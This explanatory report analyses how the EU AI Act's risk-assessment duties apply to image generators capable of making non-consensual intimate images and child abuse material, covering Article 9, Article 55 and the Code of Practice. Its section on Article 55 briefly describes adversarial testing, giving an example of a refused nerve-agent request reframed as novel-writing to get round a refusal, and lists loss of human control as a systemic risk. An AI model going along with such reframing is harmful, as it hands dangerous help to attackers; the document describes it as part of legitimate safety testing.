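# Risk assessment before release under the EU AI Act, and how it applies to AI systems that can produce harmful images

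## What does "risk assessment before release" mean in the AI Act?

The AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and takes effect in stages. In July 2026 the EU amended it through a second regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed some duties and banned AI systems that produce certain sexual images. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up edition from the law firm Osborne Clarke, contains the combined text.

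The Act does not require a risk assessment before release for every AI system. Providers of some systems must carry out a full assessment before anyone in the EU may buy or use them. Developers of the most advanced models must do a different assessment, and most AI products need none. The legal scholar Smuha (2025) states in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024* that systems outside the Act's categories face no new requirements. So whether a company must assess the risk that its product will make harmful images depends on the product's category, and an image generator can fall into several categories at once.

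The Act defines "risk" as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, but it does not define "risk assessment". *Overview of Risk Assessment and Management for Intelligent Systems under the AI Act* (Irigoyen, Daza and colleagues, 2026) splits the work into identifying the sources of harm and then analysing how likely and how serious each one is. For an image generator, this could mean listing the ways a user could get it to undress a person in a photograph, then estimating how often such attempts succeed and what harm they do to the victim.

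### The moment of release

Smuha describes the Act as essentially product safety legislation. A toy manufacturer has to make sure a toy is safe before selling it, and the Act applies the same logic to software. The central legal event is "placing on the market", which means making an AI system or a general-purpose model available on the EU market for the first time. The supply has to be part of a commercial activity, but it doesn't have to be paid for, so a free chatbot counts. A related term, "putting into service", covers a provider that supplies a system directly to its first user or starts using the system itself. A bank that builds a tool only for its own staff would be putting it into service.

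"Before release" means before a system is placed on the market. Suppose a company trains an image model, builds it into a chatbot and offers the chatbot on a social network. The company places the chatbot on the market on the day people in the EU can first use it, and most of the Act's heavy duties apply to that launch. If an advertising agency starts making pictures for its clients with the chatbot six months later, that is "use", for which the Act has other, mostly lighter rules. The Act treats these as separate events, although people would generally call both "deployment".

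The AI Act makes assessment a condition of release for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains that before placing such a system on the market, the provider must put it through a conformity assessment, a procedure to show that it meets the Act's requirements. The Act does not apply to research, testing or development before release, such as training a model and probing it for weaknesses, although other EU law still does. Trials in real-world conditions are not exempt. A provider that skips the conformity assessment therefore breaches the Act when it releases the system, not during development.

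Software also changes after launch, which makes it hard to apply the word "first" to a product that gains new features every few weeks. Providers of high-risk systems must repeat the conformity assessment after a "substantial modification". But the definition of that term refers to an initial conformity assessment, which an ordinary chatbot never had, so it is less clear whether adding a photo-editing button to one counts as a new release. The ban on sexual imagery partly avoids this problem, because the safeguards it requires include correcting misuse discovered later.

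### Systems, models and the people responsible for them

The Act defines an AI system as a machine-based system that works with some degree of autonomy and infers from its input how to produce outputs such as content, predictions or decisions. It does not define "AI model" on its own. In ordinary technical usage, the model is the trained component inside the system, a very large set of numbers that a developer has adjusted using data. In the example, the image model turns a written description into a picture. The chatbot adds the text box, the user accounts, the button for uploading a photograph, and the filters that refuse certain requests or block certain pictures.

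Two chatbots can use the same model, one with strict filters and the other with none. The rules also differ for models and systems, since the ban on sexual imagery covers systems while the duty to assess "systemic" risks covers models.

A general-purpose AI model shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and can be built into many different products. A model that answers questions, writes code and draws pictures clearly qualifies, while one that only sharpens X-ray images does not. A model that only draws, but can draw anything a user describes, is harder to classify because the definition sets no minimum number of tasks and no test for whether two tasks are distinct.

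Under the Act, a provider develops a system or general-purpose model, or has one developed, and releases it under its own name or trademark. Our company is the provider of the chatbot. It is also the provider of the model if the model is general enough and the company places it on the market. A deployer uses a system under its own authority, as the advertising agency does. The social network looks like a "distributor" if a separate business runs it and only carries the chatbot under the developer's name, but it becomes the provider if it commissions a chatbot and puts its own name on it.

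Someone who uses the chatbot at home for non-professional purposes is not a deployer. A teenager who uploads a classmate's photograph to it may well commit an offence under national law, but has no duties under the AI Act. For images made by private users, the Act therefore has to rely mainly on the provider's duties.

The Act applies to companies outside the EU that place AI systems on the EU market. It exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk, involve prohibited practices or are subject to transparency duties. Releasing an image generator as open source therefore does not exempt it from the ban.

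### The Act's levels

The Council of the EU's *Artificial intelligence act* presents the law as a pyramid with four levels of risk. At the top are prohibited practices, such as social scoring and certain kinds of manipulation. The newest prohibition covers non-consensual intimate imagery and child sexual abuse material and has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026). It applies to systems built to make such material and, under certain conditions, to general image generators without adequate safeguards.

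The next tier down is high-risk systems, which carry the Act's fullest risk-assessment duties. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of a regulated product or is itself such a product (some medical software, for example), or if its provider intends it for one of a list of sensitive uses, such as recruitment, credit scoring and policing. The European Commission explains that the classification depends on the system's intended purpose. This is the purpose the provider states in its instructions, advertising and technical documentation. A chatbot that a company markets for making amusing pictures does not become high-risk just because some of the pictures could seriously harm someone.

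The third level consists of transparency duties. Providers of generative systems must make their output identifiable as AI-made, and certain content, including deep fakes, needs a visible label, as the European Commission notes. These rules protect viewers from being fooled, but they do much less for the person in the picture, because labelling a fake nude doesn't remove it.

All other AI systems form the base of the pyramid. The Council of the EU places spam filters and video games there and describes them as not regulated by the Act, though one light duty does apply to providers and deployers of AI systems in general. They must take measures to support "AI literacy", meaning their staff's understanding of the technology. The amended wording, which the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces, adds that nobody has to guarantee any particular level of literacy.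 A company can meet this duty without assessing what its product might do.

The Act regulates general-purpose models separately from the risk pyramid. Their providers must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some exemptions for open-source models. Only providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must also assess and mitigate risk. Systemic risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The Act presumes it when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (individual arithmetic steps), though the European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. It is less clear whether the risks providers must assess include harmful images.

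The pyramid can mislead because its levels overlap. The Council puts systems that generate content on the third level and "nudifier" apps at the top, but a single chatbot can belong to both. Its output must be marked as AI-generated, and if its safeguards are poor enough, it may also be illegal to sell. Separate duties may also apply to the model inside it.

| Route | When it reaches an image generator | What it requires |
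|---|---|---|
| Ban on certain sexual imagery | The system's purpose is to make such material, or it foreseeably can and lacks adequate safeguards | Staying off the market, or effective safeguards; no assessment by name |
| High-risk duties | The provider intends it for a listed sensitive use, or it is a regulated product or safety component | Risk management and a conformity assessment |
| Transparency duties | The system generates or alters images | Marking and labelling; no risk assessment |
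| General-purpose model duties | The underlying model is general enough | Documentation and copyright measures; no risk assessment |
| Systemic-risk duties | The underlying model is among the most advanced | Assessment and mitigation of systemic risks |
| Digital Services Act, the EU's separate law on online platforms | A very large platform offers or carries it | The platform's own risk assessment |

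### The images at issue

The amended Act describes non-consensual intimate material as realistic imagery, video, audio or similar material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without the person's explicit consent. The consent must cover the generation or alteration itself, so posing for a photograph, even a nude one, does not count as consent to what an AI system makes from it.

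For child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the Act uses the definitions in Directive 2011/93/EU, the EU's criminal-law directive on the sexual abuse of children. These cover sexual material depicting children, including wholly or partly synthetic material. For this material, the ban applies whether or not the child is identifiable and regardless of consent.

The Act treats other harmful images unevenly. Deceptive images mostly count as "deep fakes", which are AI-made or altered content that resembles existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. An example is a fabricated photograph of a politician taking a bribe. The Act mainly requires deep fakes to be labelled. None of its prohibited practices specifically covers violent or gory images. If the Act requires anyone to assess the risk of these images, it is probably through the duties on the most advanced models.

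The best figures on scale are for child sexual abuse material (CSAM). The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation that finds such material online and works to have it removed, identified 4,586 realistic AI-generated images in 2025, about 1% of the 449,298 abuse images it recorded that year (*AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*). In October the IWF (2026) announced that it had found more AI images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Pandey (2026), in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%*, gives the half-year count as 6,310. The number of AI-generated videos has grown faster, from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025, according to the IWF's *AI-generated child sexual abuse* (2026).

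These counts cover what one organisation's analysts found and judged criminal under British law. The true volume is surely larger, and some of the increase could reflect where the analysts looked. The counts leave out adults, whom the ban on non-consensual intimate material also protects.

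## What must providers of high-risk systems assess?

Suppose a company sells political parties a tool that makes pictures meant to win over voters. Annex III, the Act's list of sensitive uses, includes systems that a provider intends for influencing how people vote, if people see the output directly. The tool is therefore high-risk, and Article 9 requires its provider to have a "risk management system". This is the Act's closest equivalent to what most people would call a risk assessment before release. The requirement will apply to the uses listed in Annex III from December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from August 2028.

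### The steps of Article 9

Article 9, which Osborne Clarke reproduces in its amended form, describes a cycle that the provider plans, documents and repeats throughout the system's life. The provider first identifies and analyses the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when customers use the system as intended. For the campaign tool, these could include pictures that demean an ethnic group or mislead voters about what a candidate has done.

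The provider then estimates and evaluates the risks, both in intended use and under "reasonably foreseeable misuse". The Act defines such misuse as use that departs from the intended purpose but could result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. For example, a campaign volunteer might use the tool to make a fake nude of a rival candidate. People have made such images with many image generators, so no provider could plausibly call this misuse unforeseeable. The Act therefore requires the provider of this product to assess the risk of non-consensual sexual images.

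The provider must also evaluate risks that emerge from post-market monitoring data, which it collects once customers are using the system. Examples include complaints and logs of blocked requests. A new product has no such data, so this step matters mainly from the second version onwards.

Next come the measures to reduce the risks, for which Article 9 sets an order:

1. The provider eliminates or reduces risks through the system's design and development, as far as this is technically feasible. It could train the image model without any nude pictures, for instance.
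2. Where risks remain, it adds mitigation and control measures where appropriate, such as a filter that checks each picture before the user sees it.
3. It gives deployers the information they need and, where appropriate, trains them.

A provider therefore can't substitute a warning in the manual for a filter it could have built. It must also consider how much its customers are likely to know. A tool for volunteers needs more built-in protection than one for trained specialists.

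The Article is unclear about whether providers must address risks from misuse. One paragraph ties the measures to the risks that the provider identified in intended use. Another requires the provider to eliminate or reduce the risks it identified and evaluated at any stage, including those from misuse. The broader reading makes more sense, since there would be little point in making a provider estimate the risk of fake nudes without requiring it to reduce that risk.

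Article 9 covers only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information. The maker of the campaign tool has to deal with the fake nudes its product can make, but probably not with a general loss of trust in photographs, which no single company can do much about.

After taking these measures, the provider must consider the remaining, or "residual", risk, which must be acceptable for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Article does not define "acceptable" or specify who decides, so in practice the provider makes the first judgement.

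Testing supports all of these steps. The provider may test at any time during development, but must test before placing the system on the market. It has to choose its metrics and "probabilistic thresholds" beforehand. For example, it could decide that testers will make 10,000 attempts to get a nude picture of a real person, and that it will not release the tool if more than five succeed. Setting the limit in advance stops the provider from loosening it after seeing the results, but nothing in the Article prevents it from choosing a loose limit at the start.

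Providers must also consider whether the system, given its intended purpose, is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups. Providers that already run a risk management process under another EU law can combine it with the one the AI Act requires.

### From risk assessment to CE marking

The provider records the results in the technical documentation, which it must complete before release and keep up to date. Annex IV of the Act lists the required contents, including a detailed description of the risk management system, the foreseeable unintended outcomes, the metrics the provider used, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

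Article 17 requires providers to have a quality management system, which is a set of written policies and procedures for developing, testing and monitoring their AI systems, handling data, reporting serious incidents and assigning responsibility to staff. Risk management is one part of it. The quality management system is supposed to ensure that a provider works the same way every time, while the technical documentation shows what the provider did for one product.

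The conformity assessment then checks both. For most uses in Annex III, the provider carries it out alone, under a procedure called internal control. The provider verifies that its quality management system meets the Act's requirements, examines its own technical documentation, and confirms that the design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. If everything is in order, the provider signs an EU declaration of conformity, adds the CE marking also found on toys and kettles, and in most cases registers the system in an EU database. The maker of the campaign tool could do all this without outside review of the product.

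The rules are stricter in two areas. A provider of a listed biometric system, such as one that recognises faces, may assess itself only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or the Commission's "common specifications". Otherwise the assessment must involve a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has approved. For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the relevant product law. This generally involves an outside body, because the Act classifies such AI as high-risk only if the product already needs a third-party assessment.

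For most listed uses, the company that profits from the release also decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This is normal in EU product law, and authorities can ask for the company's documentation later, but the decision depends heavily on the method the company uses.

### The deployer's assessment of fundamental rights

Article 27 requires some deployers to carry out their own assessment, called a fundamental rights impact assessment. The requirement applies to public bodies and to private organisations that provide public services, for every listed use except critical infrastructure. It also applies to any deployer that uses AI to judge people's creditworthiness, or to assess risks and set prices in life and health insurance. A political party is usually neither a public body nor a provider of public services, so a party that buys the campaign tool would probably not have to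 do this assessment.

Before a state school first uses software to grade exams, for example, it must describe how the software fits into its grading, how long and how often it will use the software, and which groups of people the software is likely to affect. It must also set out the specific risks of harm to those groups, drawing on the information from the provider. The school must describe who will oversee the software and what it will do if something goes wrong, including how pupils can complain. It then sends the results to the national market surveillance authority. The school may reuse an earlier assessment of a similar case, and it can build on an impact assessment it has already done under data protection law.

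The rules are stricter for police who want to use live facial recognition to identify people in public places. They can get authorisation only if they have completed the assessment and registered the system. In urgent cases they may start before registering, but the Act has no such exception for the assessment.

| | Provider's risk management (Article 9) | Deployer's impact assessment (Article 27) |
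|---|---|---|
| Who owes it | Every provider of a high-risk system | Public bodies, providers of public services, and certain users of credit and insurance systems |
| When | Before release, then throughout the system's life | Before first use, with updates when the facts change |
| What it examines | The product, in intended use and foreseeable misuse | One organisation's use of the product and the people it affects |
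| Which harms | Health, safety and fundamental rights | Fundamental rights |
| What follows | The remaining risk must be acceptable | The deployer notifies the authority; the Article sets no acceptability test |

A provider can test grading software on thousands of old exams without knowing that a particular school has many pupils who are still learning the language. The deployer's assessment is meant to catch such problems.

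### Why an ordinary image generator falls outside

Suppose the same company puts the same image model into a photo-editing app for the general public. Users can change backgrounds, remove strangers from holiday pictures and try on clothes, but some will also try to make fake nude images of their classmates.

This app isn't a high-risk system. Annex I lists EU laws on products such as medical devices, lifts and toys, and the app is neither such a product nor a safety component of one. Under the amended Act, an AI system used only for convenience or user assistance is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety. Annex III covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. Producing harmful images is not on either list.

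Article 9 therefore doesn't require the company to assess the app's risks. The company also doesn't have to explain in writing why the app is not high-risk, because that duty applies only to Annex III systems that the provider considers not to be high-risk.

The Act requires a full assessment only for the campaign tool, which looks odd because sexual images of real people are surely a bigger risk in the app. The campaign tool might have a few hundred users, all working for a party that can discipline them, while the app might have millions of anonymous users.

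This happens because foreseeable misuse counts in the assessment but not in the classification, which depends on the intended purpose. There is a decent argument for this approach, since almost any general tool can do serious harm when misused. If misuse were enough to make a system high-risk, word processors with an AI assistant could end up in the same category as software that screens job applicants. A purpose test also lets a company know its duties before it starts building. But the test works badly for harms that come almost entirely from misuse, such as fake nudes made with general image generators.

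A company's advertising also helps determine the system's intended purpose. If the company promotes its photo app to political parties as a way to win votes, a line in the terms of service forbidding political use is unlikely to keep the app out of the high-risk category. Responsibility can also shift to another company. Under Article 25, a consultancy that turns the ordinary app into a tool for influencing voters becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties described above.

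A system covered by Annex III is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, for example because it only performs a narrow procedural task. Software that only crops campaign photographs to the right size might qualify for this exception. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people, so a tool that tailors its pictures to each voter's personality would always be high-risk.

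The Commission can add new uses to Annex III without a new law, but only within the eight existing areas. The new use must also pose a risk at least as great as those already on the list. In judging this, the Commission must consider how much harm has already occurred, whether the victims are vulnerable because of their age, and whether the harm is reversible. All of these criteria would favor listing apps that digitally undress people, but the Commission cannot add them because ordinary image editing is outside the eight areas. Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act to make such apps high-risk, and in 2026 they chose to add a ban instead.

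The Act also required the Commission to publish guidelines on classification, with practical examples, by 2 February 2026. It missed that date and released a draft on 19 May. *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays* (Duball, 2026) reports that the draft has one part on general principles and one on each of the two routes, regulated products and listed uses. The Commission describes its examples as not exhaustive and may update them. It accepted comments until 23 June but gave no date for a final version, and it is unclear whether it has since adopted one. The final text will matter for borderline cases, such as a general design tool that is popular with campaign staff. But guidelines only interpret the Act, so they cannot make ordinary image generation a listed use.

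### The dispute over measuring risk

Even where Article 9 applies, providers do not get a method for calculating risk. The Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) notes that this definition sounds like a formula, but reports finding no specific way of calculating it anywhere from the Commission's original impact assessment to its later guidelines.

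Assessing probability is itself difficult, because the provider must first decide which event to count. Suppose one request in 100,000 to an image generator produces a sexual picture of a real person. The probability per request is 0.001%. If users send ten million requests a day, the system makes about 100 such pictures daily, and the probability of at least one is practically 100%. Now suppose someone's former partner has a photograph of them and deliberately tries 200 times to make such a picture. If one attempt in a hundred succeeds, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. All of these figures could be true of the same system, so a provider that is free to choose among them will be tempted to report 0.001%.

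Providers can also combine probability with severity in more than one way. Multiplying them gives a harm with severity 1 and a probability of 10% the same score, 0.1, as a harm with severity 100 and a probability of 0.1%. Many people would consider the second much worse if it were an image of child abuse and the first were an ugly picture. Gasiola and colleagues argue that the Act implies a "severity-first" approach, which would give the graver harm more weight.

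Gasiola and colleagues cite other legal scholars who object to putting numbers on fundamental rights at all. Human dignity, for example, has no obvious unit. Gasiola and colleagues think that measurement and rights can be reconciled in two steps. The first step is to weigh the possible harm against the system's legitimate purpose. Their example is emotion recognition at work, which the Act generally bans but allows for medical and safety reasons. By the same reasoning, a capability could be justified in a tool that draws accurate anatomy for surgeons but not in a party-photo app. The second step is to weigh the reduction in risk against the burden that regulation places on companies and authorities.

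Their main worry is "risk hacking". Companies gain by assessing risk as low because higher assessed risk brings heavier duties. If providers and deployers can also choose the assessment method, they may choose one that puts their system in a category with lighter duties. The exception for listed systems without significant risk is an obvious place to try this.

Research does not yet offer a replacement. Irigoyen and colleagues conclude that current methods are often theoretical or specific to one field, and have not been thoroughly tested in different kinds of organisations. Governments can still prescribe a method. Canada requires federal bodies that automate decisions about people to answer 51 questions about risk and 34 about mitigation, and the answers place the project on one of four levels. Each level has its own safeguards, and the highest includes outside review. The questionnaire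 is fairly crude, but departments that give the same answers get the same score.

### What the standards will and won't settle

The EU answers this criticism by saying that harmonised standards will fill in the details. The Commission has asked two private standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards. It told the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, that it reviews each finished standard and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Authorities must then presume that a company following the standard complies with the corresponding part of the law.

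The standard for Article 9, prEN 18228, exists only as a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) sets out a process similar to the Article's but in much more detail, with separate parts on identifying hazards, estimating risk, planning tests and reviewing the overall residual risk. It makes clear that foreseeable misuse can be intentional and can come from any relevant type of user, so a provider could not exclude fake nudes from its assessment just because the user acted in bad faith.

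The draft requires providers to set objective criteria for acceptable risk but does not specify any acceptable levels. An annex offers guidance on setting such criteria for interference with fundamental rights. A company that follows the draft would still decide for itself how much risk is acceptable, but it would have to write down that decision and the reasons for it, which would make the cruder kinds of risk hacking harder.

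No general standard could set one acceptable level of risk for both exam software and surgical robots. ISO 14971, the international risk management standard for medical devices, also lets manufacturers decide what level is acceptable. But medical device makers can draw on decades of accident data, and outside bodies check the riskier devices. Most providers of listed AI systems will have neither that data nor outside checks.

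The standards are also late. CEN and CENELEC missed an initial deadline of April 2025 and an extended one of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing that its research service updated in October 2026. The delay was one reason the EU postponed the high-risk duties. By October 2026 only one harmonised standard was available, EN 18286 on quality management systems, which helps companies organise their work under Article 17 but is not the standard for Article 9.

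To catch up, the two organisations adopted a measure that CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional and temporary. If national members approve a draft at the enquiry stage, when they and other interested parties can comment, the organisations may publish it without a final vote and address the comments in the next version. If they do this with the risk management standard, objections to how the draft handles fundamental rights would not change the first edition.

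Outsiders also find the process hard to follow. DIN, the German standards body, opened the draft for public comment from 11 September to 11 November 2026, and its *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists copies from €173.40. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission on 27 November to make the development of the AI standards more transparent.

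The catalogue entry in iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* gives 30 March 2027 as the standard's planned publication date. The Commission would then have to review the standard and cite it in the Official Journal. Even if the organisations meet that date, providers of listed systems will have at most eight months to apply the standard before their duties begin.

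## What must developers of the most capable general-purpose models assess?

Article 9 does not apply to the photo-editing app, but Articles 51 to 55 set separate rules for the model inside it. If that model is among the most advanced in the world, its provider must assess and reduce what the Act calls systemic risks, even if people mostly use the model for ordinary photo editing. These rules have applied to new models since August 2025.

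### Which image models are general-purpose models

The Act's definition of a general-purpose model contains no numbers. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a test that is easier to apply. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a model with one billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) on a large amount of data typically takes about that much computation.

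The Commission accepts that image and video models usually have a narrower range of uses than language models. It still includes them among general-purpose models because the variety of pictures they can make lets them serve many distinct tasks. A model that only makes images is therefore usually a general-purpose model if it is large enough and can draw whatever the user describes.

A model above the compute threshold doesn't count as general-purpose if it can do only a narrow set of tasks, though an unusually versatile model below the threshold can. The Commission's examples of narrow models include one that only increases the resolution of images and one that only fills in their damaged or missing parts, each trained with 10^24 operations. Filling in part of a picture is also one way to replace someone's clothes with a naked body. A model trained only for that would be outside these rules,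 although the ban on sexual imagery could still cover an app built on it.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that ignores them takes a risk.

### The threshold for systemic risk

A model counts as having systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a hundred times the figure used to identify general-purpose models. The Commission has to adjust this threshold when technology makes it outdated, but it is still 10^25 in the amended text that Osborne Clarke reproduces. *What Open-Source Developers Need to Know about the EU AI Act's Rules* gives GPT-4o and Grok 4 as examples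 of models above it.

For many large language models, a provider can estimate the computation with a short formula:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

C is the number of operations, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens (words and fragments of words) in the training run. The 6 is there because each token takes about two operations per parameter when the model makes a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters afterwards. A model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would need:

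6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 operations

That is 3.6 times the threshold, so the Act would presume systemic risk.

The European Commission estimates the computation for one image generator from the hardware, because the formula isn't designed for such models. It multiplies the total running time of the chips by their peak speed and by the share of that speed they achieved. The model, which the Commission does not name, has one billion parameters and took 200,000 hours, or 720 million seconds, on Nvidia A100 chips. With a peak speed of 300 trillion operations per second and 50% utilisation, the result is about 1.1 × 10^23 operations.

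The language model in the example would need more than 300 times as much. The developer of the image model would have had to run the same chips for about 18.5 million hours to reach 10^25. The Commission chose this model because it is small, and newer image models can be much larger. But even a model that used ten times as much computation would reach only about a ninth of the threshold. This is why many dedicated image generators have no systemic-risk duties.

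The Commission's image model is also barely above the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models. If the chips had run at 45% of their peak speed instead of 50%, the estimate would be 9.7 × 10^22, which is below the threshold. The Commission accepts estimates with a 30% margin of error, so whether a model of this size exceeds the threshold could depend on the provider's assumptions.

Whether the systemic-risk duties cover a chatbot's image generator also depends on how the chatbot is designed. Some chatbots use a very large model that generates pictures itself, so the image generator is part of a model above the threshold. Others pass the user's request to a separate image model, which may be far below the threshold. Two chatbots could therefore produce the same fake nude even though the duties cover the image generator in only one of them.

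Providers have to count all the computation that contributes to the model's abilities, including fine-tuning and creating unpublished synthetic data. If a provider generates 100 training examples and keeps the best ten, it has to count the computation for all 100. It can leave out safety testing and failed experiments. If the model learned from a larger one, a technique called distillation, the provider can also leave out the larger model's original training. This exclusion could matter a lot, because distillation can give a model trained with fairly little computation some of the abilities of one that took much more.

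### Notification, rebuttal and designation

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed or will pass the threshold of 10^25 floating-point operations in training. The Commission expects developers to estimate the computation before the main training run, since they have to reserve the chips in advance. The language model in the example would cross the threshold after about 4.2 trillion of its 15 trillion tokens, but its provider couldn't wait until then to notify the Commission. So the Commission may learn of a model months before its release.

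In the same notification, the provider can argue that its model is an exception. It must supply evidence, such as actual or forecast benchmark results, and the Commission will check whether this clearly casts doubt on the presumption. The model is compared with the most advanced models at the time, so as those improve, the argument may become easier to make for models only slightly above 10^25.

A company can't avoid the classification by promising strong filters or other safety measures, because the Commission considers that the model still poses the risks those measures are meant to reduce. The company's duties continue while the Commission reviews its argument against the classification, and they end only when the Commission tells the company that it has accepted that argument.

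The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel of independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its benchmark results and how widely it is used in the EU. A very popular image generator might qualify this way, but only if the Commission concluded that its capabilities or impact were equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider's duties would start when it learned of the decision. It could ask for a reassessment after six months at the earliest, and only with new reasons.

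Companies that adapt someone else's model rarely take on these duties. As a rule of thumb, the Commission treats them as the provider of the adapted model only if the adaptation used more than a third of the original training computation. For the image model above, that is about 67,000 hours on the same chips. Retraining the model on a few thousand nude photographs takes only a tiny fraction of that. It could make the model far more dangerous without giving the person who did it any duties under these Articles.

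### What Articles 53 and 55 require

Article 53 requires providers of all general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, including a description of their tests and the results, and to give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. Providers must also tell companies that build on a model what it can and can't do. Providers of free and open-source models without systemic risk are exempt from these two duties, but they still need a copyright policy and a summary of their training content. The exemption applies only if they neither charge for the model nor make money from it in other ways.

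Article 53 mostly imposes documentation duties. A provider that never checked whether its image model makes fake nudes could probably comply by accurately describing the tests it did run.

Article 55 adds four duties for providers of models with systemic risk. First, they must evaluate the model using standardised, state-of-the-art methods. This includes carrying out and documenting adversarial testing, in which testers try to get round the model's safeguards. For example, a tester might ask for help making a nerve agent, get a refusal, and then ask again while pretending to write a novel about a chemist.

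The provider must also assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources. This duty covers risks from the model's development, release and use, and it requires more than testing. If a test shows that the model can find security holes in software, for example, the provider must also consider who would use this ability, how much damage they could do and how to prevent it.

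The provider must also track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. The Act defines these as events that lead to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission also counts serious cybersecurity breaches, such as the theft of a model.

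Finally, the provider must protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. A thief who copies the model's parameters can run it without the provider's filters, so poor security could make the other measures pointless.

Article 55 doesn't prescribe a method or set a date for completing the assessment. It also has no equivalent of the conformity assessment and CE marking for high-risk systems.

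### How the Code of Practice works

The details are in the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* from July 2025. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, according to the Future of Life Institute. The Code's safety and security chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) describes a process for deciding whether a model is safe enough to release.

A company that signs up first writes a framework, its general plan for managing systemic risk. In it, the company explains how it will decide whether a risk is acceptable, what protections it will add as its models become more capable, and who is responsible for what. It also estimates when its models will reach the next level of risk.

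For each model, the company then identifies the systemic risks. It must always include four:

- help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of human control over the model
- large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

The developer must also make its own list of other possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society, and decide which of them are systemic. Harmful images are not one of the four fixed risks, so they can enter the assessment only through this list.

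The company then analyzes each risk by developing scenarios for how it could lead to harm, gathering outside information such as records of past incidents, testing the model, and estimating the probability and severity of the harm. The estimate can be a number or a label such as "moderate" or "critical". The Code therefore leaves the dispute over measuring risk unsettled, as does the draft standard for Article 9.

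It demands much more of the tests themselves. Testers must be at least as good at getting dangerous behaviour out of the model as the people likely to misuse it. Where appropriate, they should have access to the version with the fewest safeguards. Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days suitable for most tests. The company should also take into account other software the model is likely to work with, which for a chatbot's language model could include a separate image generator.

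Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. The company can skip this if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it looked early for qualified evaluators and found none. If it found none, it must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The company normally makes that decision using "risk tiers", measurable levels based mainly on what the model can do. For example, a model might reach one cyberattack tier if it can break into a well-defended company network without expert help. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. The company also needs a safety margin, because its tests may have missed something or users may find a way around its filters.

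If a risk is not acceptable, the company may not release the model as planned. It must add protections, then identify and analyse the risks again and decide whether they are now acceptable. It could remove dangerous material from the training data, filter requests and answers, train the model to refuse, or initially limit access to vetted users. Samwald and colleagues require these measures to withstand deliberate attempts to defeat them.

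The last document is the model report for the AI Office. It explains why the company considers the risks acceptable and under what conditions they would no longer be acceptable. It includes all test results relevant to systemic risk, at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by outside evaluators.

The company still sets its own limits, as under Article 9. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn in *Regulating AI Agents* that giving providers this much discretion could weaken the constraints on AI agents, systems that carry out complex tasks with little supervision. The same concern applies to other uses of these models. But signatories must send their reasoning to the regulator, while most providers of high-risk systems only have to keep theirs on file in case an authority asks for it.

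### What must be finished before release

Suppose a company estimates on 1 February 2027 that a planned model will exceed 10^25 operations, and releases it on 1 September. If the company has signed the Code and uses all the time available, its calendar looks like this:

| Date | What the company must have done |
|---|---|
| 15 February 2027 | Notified the Commission |
| 15 March 2027 | Approved its framework, which it must send to the AI Office within five business days |
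| Before 1 September 2027 | Completed the full assessment, added any protections needed, found the remaining risks acceptable and written the model report |
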